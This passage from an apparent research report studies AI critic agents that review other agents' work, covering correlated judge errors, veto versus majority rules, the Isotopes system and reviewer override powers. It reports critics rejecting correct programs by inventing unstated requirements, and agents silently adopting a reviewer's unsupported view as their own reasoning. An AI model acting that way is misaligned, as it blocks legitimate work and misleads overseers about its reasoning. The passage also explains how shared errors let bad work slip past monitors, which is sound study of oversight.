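If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority of three people. The tree needs an average of 1.38 people per case, while the majority needs 2.42, even if it consults the third person only when the first two disagree.

Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the human majority on all six, and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the machine alone was even more accurate on all six. The case for the tree therefore depends on wanting a person to approve every decision, for legal or ethical reasons.

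The machine's setting can also turn the tree into a veto. Suppose a positive verdict releases the work. If the machine always rejects, both people have to approve, whereas one person's approval is enough if it always approves. Settings in between give a range of compromises without changing the procedure.

A team of AI critics can use the same procedure, with two cheap critics and a slower or more expensive third that judges only their disagreements. The outcome is the same as a majority vote of all three. Bad work passes without reaching the third critic when the first two both approve it. If each of them approves 30% of bad work, both will approve 9% of it when their errors are independent, and about 17% with the error correlation typical of different AI models.

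### When the majority is wrong

A vote count discards the reasons behind the votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that tries to use those reasons. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches where the agents' reasoning diverges. At each split, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. If the auditor isn't confident, the system keeps several branches open and compares the complete arguments at the end.

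Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on cases in which the majority had been wrong and a minority right. They then used it in place of the final vote in five existing multi-agent systems. Average accuracy across four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions was 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points higher than with majority voting. It was 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than with a single judge that read all the reasoning, and the auditor used about 45% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes).

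The benefit is clearest where the majority was wrong but at least one agent had the right answer. A majority vote fails in all these cases. AgentAuditor chose the right answer in 65% of them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. The single judge managed 73% on AMC. For GSM8K, the paper's table lists the judge at 6.7%, but the text describes a gap of roughly 9 points, which would put it near 56%, so either the table or the text must be wrong.

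The auditor also overturned some majorities that were right, about 3% of them on GSM8K and 8% on AMC. In this report's terms it has an override, because it can replace the group's answer with one that most agents rejected. Across the four sets, majorities were wrong on more than 40% of questions on average, so the small overall gain suggests that in many of those cases no agent had the right answer. An auditor that only chooses between the agents' answers can't correct those cases. All the models tested were small, and with the strongest, the improvement on GSM8K was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

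### Measuring shared errors

The most detailed study of how often AI judges fail on the same cases is Li and Hai (2026), *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They extend Sah and Stiglitz's model to judges whose errors are correlated, and test it on 28 language models. Twenty were downloadable models from ten families, and eight were commercial models from different companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

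The models judged 1,557 items in four tasks:

- 400 claims, each with a piece of evidence that supported or refuted it
- 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, half with a planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 of them with a planted fault that made them fail a test
- 400 answers to questions, half of them true and half plausible misconceptions

Each model judged every item once at temperature 0, where it gives its most likely answer, and three times at temperature 0.7, where its answer is partly random. This produced 174,384 votes, each either "approve" or "reject".

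Li and Hai treat each verdict as the result of a hidden score with a shared part and a private part:

$$Z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\;W+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i$$

Here *W* is the same for every judge and represents whatever makes a case misleading to all of them, while *ε<sub>i</sub>* is specific to judge *i*. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The *latent error correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from *W*. When ρ is 0, the judges err independently, and when it is 1, they all make the same errors.

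The correlation between downloadable models from different families averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. If two judges are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, both are wrong on 4% of cases. With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on about 10%, so when one is wrong, the other is too about half the time.

Asking the same model again is nearly useless. The median correlation between repeated samples from one model was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking a majority vote over three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

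### Why more voters stop helping

The earlier result that a large enough committee makes almost no mistakes holds only if the judges err independently. When they share errors, some mistakes remain no matter how many judges vote.

Suppose each judge is right with probability *p*. In the model, a judge is right when its score is no higher than Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. Now take a case for which the shared part *W* has the value *w*. What remains of each score is private, so for this case the judges are independent, and each is right with probability

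$$q(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,w}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

With an unlimited number of judges, the share who get the case right is exactly *q*(*w*). The majority is wrong if this share is below one half, which happens when the numerator is negative, or in other words when *w* is greater than Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)/√ρ. The chance of such a case is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

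For judges who are right 80% of the time, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is about 0.84. Dividing by the square root of 0.6 gives 1.09, and a standard normal variable exceeds that about 14% of the time. Going from one judge to an infinite number therefore lowers the error rate from 20% to 14%. Three judges achieve about half of that reduction, with an error rate of 17%. If they were independent, their error rate would be 10%.

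The floor depends heavily on ρ. Li and Hai's estimates for individual pairs of models mostly lie between 0.24 and 0.85, which would put the floor between 4% and 18%. Turkmen and colleagues separately derived the same expression for the best possible way of pooling the verdicts, assuming that good and bad cases are equally common and all pairs are equally correlated. Under those assumptions, even the best weighting can't get below the floor.

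The votes show a similar pattern. When Li and Hai enlarged committees from three models to 25, the average loss fell from 0.245 to 0.194 on the claims, from 0.527 to 0.458 on the programs and from 0.522 to 0.467 on the misconceptions. It rose slightly on the mathematics, from 0.895 to 0.921. Many of the small models did little better than chance there, and adding near-random votes doesn't improve the result.

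### Shared errors weaken vetoes too

A veto has the same problem. A single objection is enough to block an action, but if all the critics miss the same fault, none of them will object.

In the three-critic example, each critic rejects 10% of good work and approves 30% of bad work. The table uses Li and Hai's model, with the same ρ for good and bad work, to show what happens as the critics' errors become more correlated.

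| Error correlation | Veto: good work blocked | Veto: bad work passed | Majority: good work blocked | Majority: bad work passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 27.1% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 0.6 | 20.5% | 12.1% | 7.3% | 27.6% |
| 1 (copies) | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

If the critics are copies of one another, false acceptance under the veto rises from 2.7% to 30%, the same as for one critic. Under the majority rule it is also 30%. At a correlation of 0.6, the veto lets through more than four times as much bad work as it would if the critics' errors were independent.

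The veto also wrongly blocks fewer drafts when critics share errors, because their false alarms tend to fall on the same drafts. With independent critics, the veto was better than a majority vote only when κ was above 1.29, but at a correlation of 0.6 it is better whenever κ is above about 0.85. Shared errors are therefore a reason to trust both rules less, but a poor reason to switch from vetoes to a majority vote.

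The regulatory filing from the earlier example has a κ of about 11. With independent critics, three approvals are 27 times as common for good work as for bad, which is easily enough to justify release. If the correlation between critics is 0.6, three approvals are only 6.6 times as common, so even unanimous approval is too weak and the filing needs a better check before it goes out.

### When unanimous approval is weak evidence

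So far, this section has assumed that voters' errors are equally correlated on good and bad work. If their errors cluster more on bad work, work approved unanimously can be more likely to be bad than work approved with one dissenter.

Suppose the three critics make their mistakes independently on good work but always make the same ones on bad work. A bad draft then gets either three approvals (30% of the time) or none (70%). A good draft gets two approvals 24% of the time, because one critic raises a false alarm. A split verdict would therefore prove that the draft is good, while unanimous approval would leave real doubt.

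Real critics aren't perfect copies of each other, but the effect can still occur. In Li and Hai's example with nine judges, eight approvals are stronger evidence of quality than nine. They connect this to research on forensic evidence, where agreement that looks too complete can point to a fault in the procedure. In a team of agents, the equivalent might be a report with a convincing but false source that every critic trusts.

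No *k*-of-*n* rule can handle this, because any such rule that accepts eight approvals also accepts nine. A designer who suspects such clustering can send a sample of unanimously approved work to a different kind of check. Li and Hai found stronger correlation on bad items for some pairs of models, mainly in the claims and misconceptions tasks. On average, though, the two correlations were almost equal, so clustering is worth testing for, but most unanimous approvals probably deserve more trust than split ones.

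### Choosing the threshold from past votes

Li and Hai also tested whether measured error rates and correlations can help a designer choose *k*. They estimated both from the odd-numbered items, used them to predict the loss under every possible threshold, and checked the predictions on the even-numbered items. The committees had three to nine members, and κ ranged from 0.25 to 4.

The model with correlations predicted the committees' actual losses well, explaining 96.7% of the variation, compared with 84.0% for a model that assumed independence. The next table gives the average loss for each of three ways of choosing a threshold. Li and Hai multiply the loss by 100.

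| How the threshold is chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| By error rates and κ, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| By error rates, κ and measured correlations | 50.77 |

The loss falls by about 16% in total, and more than four fifths of that reduction comes from taking the costs and error rates into account. Modelling the correlations adds 1.73 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 2.33. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so many of those differences must have had little effect on the loss.

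Anyone who has error rates but too few examples to estimate correlations can therefore get most of the benefit from the formula for independent critics. The result is less reassuring when the stakes are high, because Li and Hai's tests stop at a κ of 4 and the filing above has a κ of 11. For that filing, the assumption of independence gives the right threshold, which is approval by all three critics, but doesn't reveal that even this isn't enough.

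Choosing the threshold well reduced the loss by 20% for committees that included different models, but by only 2% for committees of repeated samples from one model. Members that are near-copies of each other nearly always vote the same way, so every threshold gives almost the same result.

The study has clear limits. The judges gave one-word verdicts with their reasoning switched off and had no tools, so they were simpler than the critics in a working team of agents. The correlation between two judges can't be measured reliably if one of them approves or rejects almost everything. More than three quarters of the committees' estimated correlation tables also needed a mathematical correction before the model could use them. The average of 0.6 is a reasonable first guess for a new panel, but it can't replace measuring the panel itself.

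### What different vendors, tools and information change

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues draw their critics from different vendors so that the critics miss different errors. They compare relying on a single provider to hiring everyone from the same institution.

Li and Hai's data only partly support the case for mixing vendors. Using different models is far better than sampling one model repeatedly, but models from different families were no less correlated than models from the same family. On bad items, the raw average correlation was higher across families (0.60) than within them (0.48). However, the two groups of pairs differed in size and ability, and Li and Hai found no clear difference after adjusting for ability and task.

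*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts on social media, gives more support for mixing model families. Majority votes of three models generally agreed better with crowd workers' labels, particularly when the models came from different families. Agreement with people does not measure shared error, because the same posts may mislead both the people and the models. Neither study shows that a new vendor's model will necessarily catch what the current one misses. A designer should compare the two models' mistakes on the same cases before paying for both.

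Asking models to reason before they answer may reduce shared errors. When Li and Hai did this with 11 downloadable models, the estimated correlation on bad items fell in all four tasks, although the fall in mathematics could be due to chance. For the eight commercial models, they found no clear change in the two tasks where they could measure it. On the claims task, reasoning also lowered the correlation between repeated samples from one model from 1.00 to 0.80. Different models that reasoned had a correlation of 0.38 on the same task, so they were still a better choice than repeated samples from one model.

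A critic with a tool can catch errors that models reading the same text all miss. In Li and Hai's code task, every faulty program failed at least one official test, so a critic that ran those tests would have caught all the planted faults, including those that every model reading the code missed. But three critics given the same incomplete tests would again share an error, because they would all miss any fault the tests didn't cover.

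Giving judges different information may have the same effect. In five of Berger and colleagues' six datasets, people's verdicts were more correlated with each other than with the machine's, which is one reason the machine was a useful second judge. With three AI critics, one could read the draft, another could recompute the figures from the original data, and the third could see the user's request but not the writer's plan. If all three see only the draft and the writer's summary of the data, they will probably miss the same mistake in the summary, even if different companies made the critics.

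## Setting up critics that can refuse work

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe the Isotopes system in enough detail for a reader to follow a task from the user's request to the finished analysis, and they report the outcomes of 522 real sessions.

### Agreeing on the criteria first

A planner agent breaks the user's request into steps and records which steps depend on others. It also writes *acceptance criteria*, the conditions that the work must meet. The system doesn't start work until the user has reviewed and approved the plan and the criteria.

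Writing the criteria first limits what a critic can reasonably object to. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five language models whether short programs met their written requirements. They classified 4,190 explanations the models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 14% of them, the model had added a requirement nobody had stated, and in another 12% it had misread one. A list of criteria makes an invented requirement easier to spot, though it won't stop a critic from misreading the criteria.

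Asking the user to approve the plan should catch any misunderstanding of the request, but it doesn't always. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues list misstated intentions among the reasons users rejected results that every critic had approved. People may not realise what they left out until they see the result.

In the team of agents that Anthropic used to build applications, the agents settled the criteria themselves. Before each chunk of work, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. One of these "sprint contracts" contained 27 criteria for a video game's level editor. The evaluator then clicked through the running application like a user, and its objections were specific enough for the generator to act on without further investigation.

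This arrangement suits work whose details nobody knows at the start. The planner kept to the broad design because a technical mistake in the plan would have carried over into everything built on it. The drawback is that the producer helps set the criteria for judging its own work, so the evaluator has to reject weak criteria as well as weak work.

Criteria can cover matters of taste too. The engineer replaced the question of whether a website was beautiful with four narrower ones, including whether it showed deliberate creative choices or only stock layouts. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" made the designs look more alike, so anyone writing criteria should expect the producer to follow them literally.

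### From code to critic

Once the user approves the plan, an executor agent gives each step to a small team. A writer agent produces code, which runs in a separate environment that holds the data. The agents see how the data is organised, summaries and sample rows, but not the full tables. This keeps the models' limited working memory free for reasoning, but a critic can miss an error that doesn't show up in the summaries.

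The plan critic checks whether the steps fit together and serve the user's goal. The code critic looks for errors and security problems, and the chart critic checks the visualisations. The output critic compares the result with the user's intent and the acceptance criteria. Each critic can veto work in its own domain, which suits specialists that detect different errors.

Rejected work goes back to the team that produced it, which is best placed to fix it because it already has the code and the objection. Approved work moves up to the next decision point, such as a coordinating agent, a final check or the user. The planner needs the approved result for later steps, but a record of failed attempts would only clutter its context.

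Some lessons from failed attempts do get stored in a memory that later tasks can search. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) show how this can go wrong. Their agents worked on an open problem about sending messages over an unreliable channel, and saved useful results in a shared library. Of the 93 results added, 24 came from critics' reviews of rejected proofs. In one review, the critic corrected a proof's arithmetic, noting that an equation gave 4/9, not 5/8. The library stored this correction as a standalone result, without recording that it came from a failed argument. Later agents retrieved 21 of the 24, although Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this did any harm. A memory of objections should at least record which draft each objection was about.

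The system escalates to the user after repeated rejections, though Vijayaraghavan and colleagues don't say how many, and immediately after a breach of a security or compliance rule. If critics disagree, it tries a more capable model before escalating to a person.

### Different vendors, and what happens when one fails

*Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can find faulty steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems, gives some support for running writers and critics on different vendors' models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at catching errors in its own solutions. But Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models compared, marked almost every step as correct and could not find the errors in stronger models' solutions. All three models caught Claude's errors most easily.

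A model from another vendor is a poor critic if it is much weaker than the writer. The Isotopes system starts with cheap, fast writers and more capable critics. After a rejection, it may switch to a stronger writer, whose remaining mistakes will probably be harder for the same critic to detect.

Using several vendors also gives the system more ways to fail. Xu and colleagues required three critics (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to approve each proof. In 10 of the 12 reviews, the Claude critic returned an error or an answer that the program couldn't read. The program recorded each of these as a rejection, so no proof could have passed those reviews, however good it was. The runs finished normally, and the stored verdicts looked the same as if all three critics had found faults.

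Treating an error as a rejection keeps unchecked work from getting through. Xu and colleagues suggest recording the error separately and alerting the operator, who can then rerun the review. The Isotopes system instead switches to another provider when one fails. Anyone implementing such a system should make sure the replacement critic doesn't run on the same model as the writer.

### The nine invoices

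In the paper's worked example, the system had to match nine PDF invoices from three suppliers against a company's recorded expenses. The plan had eight steps. Three extracted the data from the invoices, one for each supplier's format. The other five read the expense report, combined the invoices, standardised the suppliers' names, matched the records and produced the output. Two records could match if their amounts were within a cent, their dates were within a week and their supplier names were similar.

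The code critic rejected the first attempt at each of the three extraction steps because a required field was missing.

| Supplier | Missing field | Attempts needed | Harm if nobody had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Invoice number | 4 | Broken audit trail |
| Telecommunications | Date of issue | 2 | Expense in the wrong period |
| Cloud services | Total in dollars | 2 | Blank amounts in later steps |

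The other five steps passed on the first attempt, so the whole task took 13 attempts, five of them retries. The system matched eight invoices, worth $4,678.25. It marked the ninth, for $425, as awaiting payment, which was right because the payment fell in the next period. The session took 12.8 minutes.

These errors could easily have been missed, because the faulty code ran without crashing and produced a normal-looking table with blanks in it. But a few lines of ordinary code can check that every invoice has a number, a date and a total. A language model is more useful for errors that are hard to write a rule for, such as mistaking the subtotal for the total, and the case contains no error of that kind.

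### How 522 sessions ended

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues sorted 522 real-user sessions by how they ended. The code and chart critics form an inner loop that returns work to the team before the output critic judges the whole result.

| Outcome | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 130 | 24.9% |
| Recovered through the code critic | 337 | 64.6% |
| Recovered through the chart critic | 7 | 1.3% |
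| Recovered through the output critic | 7 | 1.3% |
| Rejected by the user | 41 | 7.9% |

The 92.1% success rate counts every session that the user did not reject, including the 130 that needed no retry. The critics recovered 351 (89.5%) of the 392 sessions with at least one retry.

Retries used 38.6% of the credits customers paid for those 392 sessions, and 21.8% of the processing time. Retries therefore added about 63% to the credits spent on first attempts. The full cost of the critics is higher, because the first attempt already includes a review.

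A few difficult sessions used most of the retry credits. The 109 sessions with six or more extra attempts used 68% of them, about 49 credits each, compared with about four each for sessions with one or two extra attempts. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues don't report how many of the 109 ended in rejection by the user, so we can't tell whether the long runs of retries were worth the credits.

All 41 sessions that users rejected were among the 392 with retries. If rejections had been equally common in both groups, about ten of them would have fallen among the 130 that passed on the first attempt. Harder tasks may lead to both retries and unhappy users, or Isotopes may have put any session that a user rejected into the retry group. If the pattern is real, the number of retries is a useful warning sign. In the Isotopes design, the manager receives only the approved result, not the number of attempts.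 Sending that number with the approval would take little effort and would let the manager or the user look more closely at work that took six tries.

Whether a critic is worth its cost also depends on what the agent it reviews can do alone. At Anthropic, a full team of agents cost over 20 times as much as a single agent when each built a video game maker. The team's game was playable, but the single agent's didn't respond to the controls. With a newer model, the critic became unnecessary on tasks the agent could already do reliably. It still helped with harder work, such as a music program whose record button responded but captured no sound.

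### What the 75% error rate counts

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say that their critics reduced the error rate from a baseline of 75% to 7.9%. The 75% is the share of sessions (392 of 522) in which the work was retried at least once, not the share that would have ended with a wrong answer without the critics.

The faults the code critic caught included syntax errors and incorrect calls to other software, which often produce an error message when the code runs. A single agent that can run its own code would have fixed many of these without a critic.

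A critic may also reject drafts that were fine. This is more likely in long tasks, because the critic can object at every step. A critic that wrongly rejects 5% of good steps would send back at least one step in about a third of flawless eight-step sessions.

Jin and Chen measured false rejections, which Isotopes did not. They took more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked models whether each program met the requirement. The models had to give only a verdict under one prompt, a verdict and an explanation under another, and a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program under the third. The table gives the results for three of the five models on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

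| Model | Prompt | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| | With explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| | With explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| | With explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| | With explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict only | 25.6% | 8.5% |
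| | With explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| | With explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

All three models rejected correct programs most often when they also had to supply a fix. This is a problem for a team that revises its work, because a rejection without reasons doesn't help the writer. A designer could ask for the verdict first, in a separate prompt, and request reasons only after a rejection.

The right prompt also depends on κ, the cost-weighted odds that the work is bad. For GPT-4o, asking for an explanation and a fix is better than asking for the verdict alone only if κ is above about 19. For Claude, the threshold is about 5. The regulatory filing in the earlier example had a κ of 11, so the longer prompt would be better for Claude, but GPT-4o should be asked for the verdict alone.

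These reviewers could not run the programs, whereas the Isotopes critics see the results of running the code. Newer models may also judge better. Still, the range of error rates shows how little can be inferred from the 75% figure. If all 130 sessions that passed at once were good, and the critics wrongly sent back 26% of good sessions, then about 46 of the 392 sent back were good from the start. At a rate of 73%, which is what GPT-4o had with the longest prompt, the number is about 355.

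Vijayaraghavan and colleagues reply that the loop corrects itself because good work moves closer to approval over repeated attempts. But if a critic approves bad work 30% of the time and judges each attempt independently, work that never improves has a 76% chance of being approved within four attempts.

The 7.9% is also uncertain because it counts only the problems that users noticed or cared about. The true rate of false acceptance could be higher, because a session with a wrong figure counts as a success if the user missed the error, or lower, because a complaint about the colour of a chart counts as a failure.

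### A prediction that has to come true

The paper also models the critics as successive layers. To predict how often an error gets past all of them, it multiplies three numbers:

$$0.75\times 0.122\times 0.854\approx 0.078$$

The first number is the share of sessions that needed a critic. The second is the share of those that the inner loop did not recover, and the third is the share of those unrecovered sessions that the output critic also failed to recover. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues note that the result matches the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected.

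It could not have come out any other way. With the original counts in place of the decimals, the calculation is

$$\frac{392}{522}\times\frac{48}{392}\times\frac{41}{48}=\frac{41}{522}$$

The 392s and the 48s cancel, leaving the number that the formula was supposed to predict. (The difference between 0.078 and 7.9% is due to rounding.) The same would happen with any counts, even if the critics always missed the same errors, so the match is not evidence that the layers fail independently.

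Testing that assumption would require both critics to judge the same faulty work. This can't be done with these sessions, because the output critic's 14.6% catch rate comes only from errors that had already escaped the inner loop, which may have been the hardest to catch.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also argue that the lack of overlap between the code and chart critics confirms the Swiss cheese model. Of the 392 sessions, 385 involved the code critic, the other seven involved the chart critic, and none involved both. But the code critic checks for faulty queries and the chart critic for badly chosen chart types, so the lack of overlap shows a division of labour rather than that one critic would catch what the other had missed.

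### Comparing the system with a single agent

The paper compares the system with a single agent on one reconciliation task, where the correct answer was a $40 discrepancy. The single agent found it in 6 of 10 trials. It gave a wrong amount in three and reported no discrepancy in one, and it sounded equally confident every time. The full system was right in 18 of 20 trials and took 4.2 minutes on average, while the single agent took one or two.

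The apparent improvement is large, but it is based on few trials. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this unusual would still arise about 14% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 26% to 88% for the single agent and 68% to 99% for the system. Twice as many trials with the same proportions would have reduced the 14% to about 1%.

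Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the critics caused it, because the full system also had a planner, several models and a separate place to run code. A fairer test would have run the same system with the critics switched off. The task is also a little unclear. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say it is the same as the nine-invoice case, but their account of that case mentions only the unpaid $425 invoice, not a $40 discrepancy.

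Six of the single agent's ten answers were $40, so a vote among all ten would have given the right answer. That is only one vote on one task, and ten runs take more compute than one, but voting was an obvious alternative to test.

### Asking the agent to check itself

In another trial, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues took five runs in which the single agent had found the $40 and asked it to verify its reconciliation. In three of the five, it changed its right answer to a wrong one.

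The conclusion that self-checking reduces accuracy comes from a test on right answers only, so self-checking had no chance to correct a wrong one. If it spoils three in five right answers, and the agent starts out right 60% of the time, self-checking would have to correct 90% of the wrong answers to break even. That seems unlikely, though the three-in-five estimate comes from only five trials.

A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested eight models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model checked its own answers, and if it marked one wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and started again from there. Samanta and colleagues also had each model check each answer nine times and compared rules for acting on the results.

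| When the model revised its answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check found an error | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks did | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of the nine did | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine did | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The second row gives every check a veto and the third uses a majority vote, so they compare the two rules directly, although only among checks by the same model. The veto caught far more wrong answers but also disturbed far more right ones. None of the four rules made self-checking worthwhile. The spoiled answers are a share of the right ones and the fixed answers are a share of the wrong ones, so the overall result depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Under every rule, self-checking did more harm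 than good if the model was initially right on more than about 37% of the questions.

Samanta and colleagues found that revision did great damage when the model flagged an answer but couldn't find a faulty step, or when it ran out of attempts. Once they restored the original answer in these cases, self-correction produced a gain at nearly every round. A team of agents can take the same precaution by keeping the first draft and showing it to the user alongside the last one if the critic never approves.

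*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that self-checking does produce better results than ordinary prompting on several kinds of task, most consistently on those whose answers are easy to verify. A reconciliation seems to be one of these, so self-checking may have failed in the Isotopes case because the prompt only asked the agent to verify its work, without telling it how. An instruction to add up the invoices again and compare the totals might have worked better.

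### Veto against vote

The 522 sessions can't show whether a veto is better than a vote, because the Isotopes critics each judged a different aspect of the work, never disagreed about the same piece, and never voted.

In three of the 12 reviews in Xu and colleagues' system, Gemini approved a proof that claimed to solve the open problem, and GPT rejected it. No expert checked those proofs, but if they were wrong, the system would have announced three false solutions with Gemini as its only critic. This is a good argument for a second critic, but it doesn't favour a veto over a vote, because no other critic approved any of the proofs and a majority rule would have blocked them too. A Gemini model had written 10 of the 12 proofs, so at least one of the three approvals was for work by the same model. Some of the protection may have come just from having a different model review the work.

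The Isotopes paper shows that a company can let critics block work in everyday use without bringing the work to a halt. Teams settled most rejections among themselves, and users turned down about one result in thirteen. The paper also gives a useful estimate of the overhead, which rises steeply when a team keeps failing. In its invoice case, a critic caught omissions that would have produced no error message.

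## Deciding what a veto may rest on and what follows it

An Isotopes critic can reject a draft on its judgment alone, which stops the work and sends the draft back for another attempt. A designer can set tighter rules for both steps. Only some objections should block a draft, while others should just require a reply, and a flawed draft shouldn't be repeatedly resubmitted until a critic happens to approve it.

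### Advise, block, replace or stop

| Power | What an objection does | Result if the critic is wrong about good work |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The producer or a manager considers it and decides | None, if they disagree with the critic |
| Block | The work can't go forward | A delay or a needless revision |
| Replace | The critic's version takes effect | Good work gives way to something worse |
| Stop | The whole run halts | Unrelated work has to wait as well |

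*AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes precisely between blocking and replacing by listing the smallest groups of participants that can complete an action. In one system, an agent could complete certain actions alone. With a model reviewer called Conseca switched on, those actions needed both the agent and the reviewer. Conseca could then block the actions, but it could not bring about an outcome of its own. If a task finishes before the review stage, which is possible on one route in the analysis, the agent still needs nobody's approval.

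A reviewer's advice can influence an agent more than the word "advice" suggests. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), which studies AI agents whose audit judgments pass through human review, warns that the agent and the reviewer no longer provide two separate checks if the agent defers to the reviewer's unsupported opinion. The agents that changed their figures mostly did not cite the reviewer, so the reviewer's view appeared in the record as the agent's own reasoning.

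### An override that needs evidence

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured how much a critic with an override improves or worsens an agent's decisions. In each task, one agent proposes one of seven options. The option must satisfy a fixed constraint and should be the best overall among those that do.

In the first set of tasks, which is spatial, the options are policies, and seven imaginary parties each have a preferred position. The policy must lie within a set distance of one protected party's position, and the best policy has the smallest total weighted distance from all seven. In the second set, the options are portfolios of public projects. A portfolio must stay within a budget and reach enough of a protected group, and the best one brings the most public benefit.

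Ali planted three proposals for each of the 96 spatial and 96 portfolio tasks: one with the best option (correct), one that broke the constraint (a violation), and one that met the constraint but wasn't the best (compliant but suboptimal). Two small downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, acted as reviewers. They recorded whether each proposal broke the constraint, along with the relevant figures and the option they recommended.

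Ali applied two rules to the same set of reviews. Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation replaces the proposal whenever a program can read the response. Under an *evidence gate*, it replaces the proposal only if a program confirms that the proposal breaks the constraint and that the recommended option satisfies it. Since the reviews are identical, any difference in the results comes from the reviewer's authority.

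| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled by broad override (of 96) | Suboptimal proposals it made optimal (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | 85 | 2 |
| Spatial | Mistral | 85 | 6 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | 57 | 49 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | 39 | 84 |

The gate spoiled no correct proposals and improved no suboptimal ones. Both results follow from the rule, because neither kind of proposal contains a violation to prove, but how much they mattered depended on the task. On the spatial tasks, the gate prevented a great deal of damage and gave up very little. On the portfolios, it gave up 51.0 percentage points of possible improvement on suboptimal proposals with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral.

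When proposals violated the constraint, the gate found the best option as often as broad override in three of the four combinations of model and task, and 2.1 points less often in the fourth, Qwen on portfolios. It also kept more final decisions within the constraint. With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, the gain on spatial tasks was 7.6 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Mistral, and the gain on portfolios was 28.5 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral.

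### How often the first agent must be right

Whether the gate is worth using depends on how many proposals are already correct. Leave violations aside, and let *c* be the share of the remaining proposals that are correct. Let *s* be the share of correct proposals that broad override spoils, and *u* the share of suboptimal ones that it makes optimal. The gate saves *cs* and gives up (1 − *c*)*u*, so it produces more optimal decisions when

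$$c>\frac{u}{s+u}$$

For the spatial tasks, the break-even share is 2/(85 + 2), or 2.3%, with Qwen and 6/(85 + 6), or 6.6%, with Mistral. For the portfolios, it is 49/(57 + 49), or 46.2%, with Qwen and 84/(39 + 84), or 68.3%, with Mistral.

Ali also let the models write their own proposals for the spatial tasks. Of Qwen's 96 proposals, 8 were correct and 14 violated the constraint. Mistral had 4 correct proposals and 3 violations. Among proposals that met the constraint, 9.8% of Qwen's were correct, which is above its break-even share, and 4.3% of Mistral's were correct, which is below its break-even share. As the formula predicts, the gate did 6.3 points better than broad override for Qwen and 2.1 points worse for Mistral, though the second difference could be chance. Broad review by Qwen did worse than no review, because it fixed two wrong decisions and changed seven right ones to wrong.

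The formula treats spoiling a correct proposal and missing an improvement as equally bad. If spoiling a correct proposal does three times as much harm as an improvement does good, the break-even share for Mistral on portfolios falls from 68.3% to about 42%. A designer who cares most about the constraint has another reason to use the gate, because broad override sometimes turned a compliant proposal into a violation.

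### Retain, replace or escalate

The reviewer always had to give a recommendation on the original form, which may have encouraged needless changes. Ali therefore repeated the test on 48 of the spatial tasks with a form that let the reviewer keep the proposal, replace it or escalate.

| Outcome under broad override (of 48) | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposal kept | 48 | 0 |
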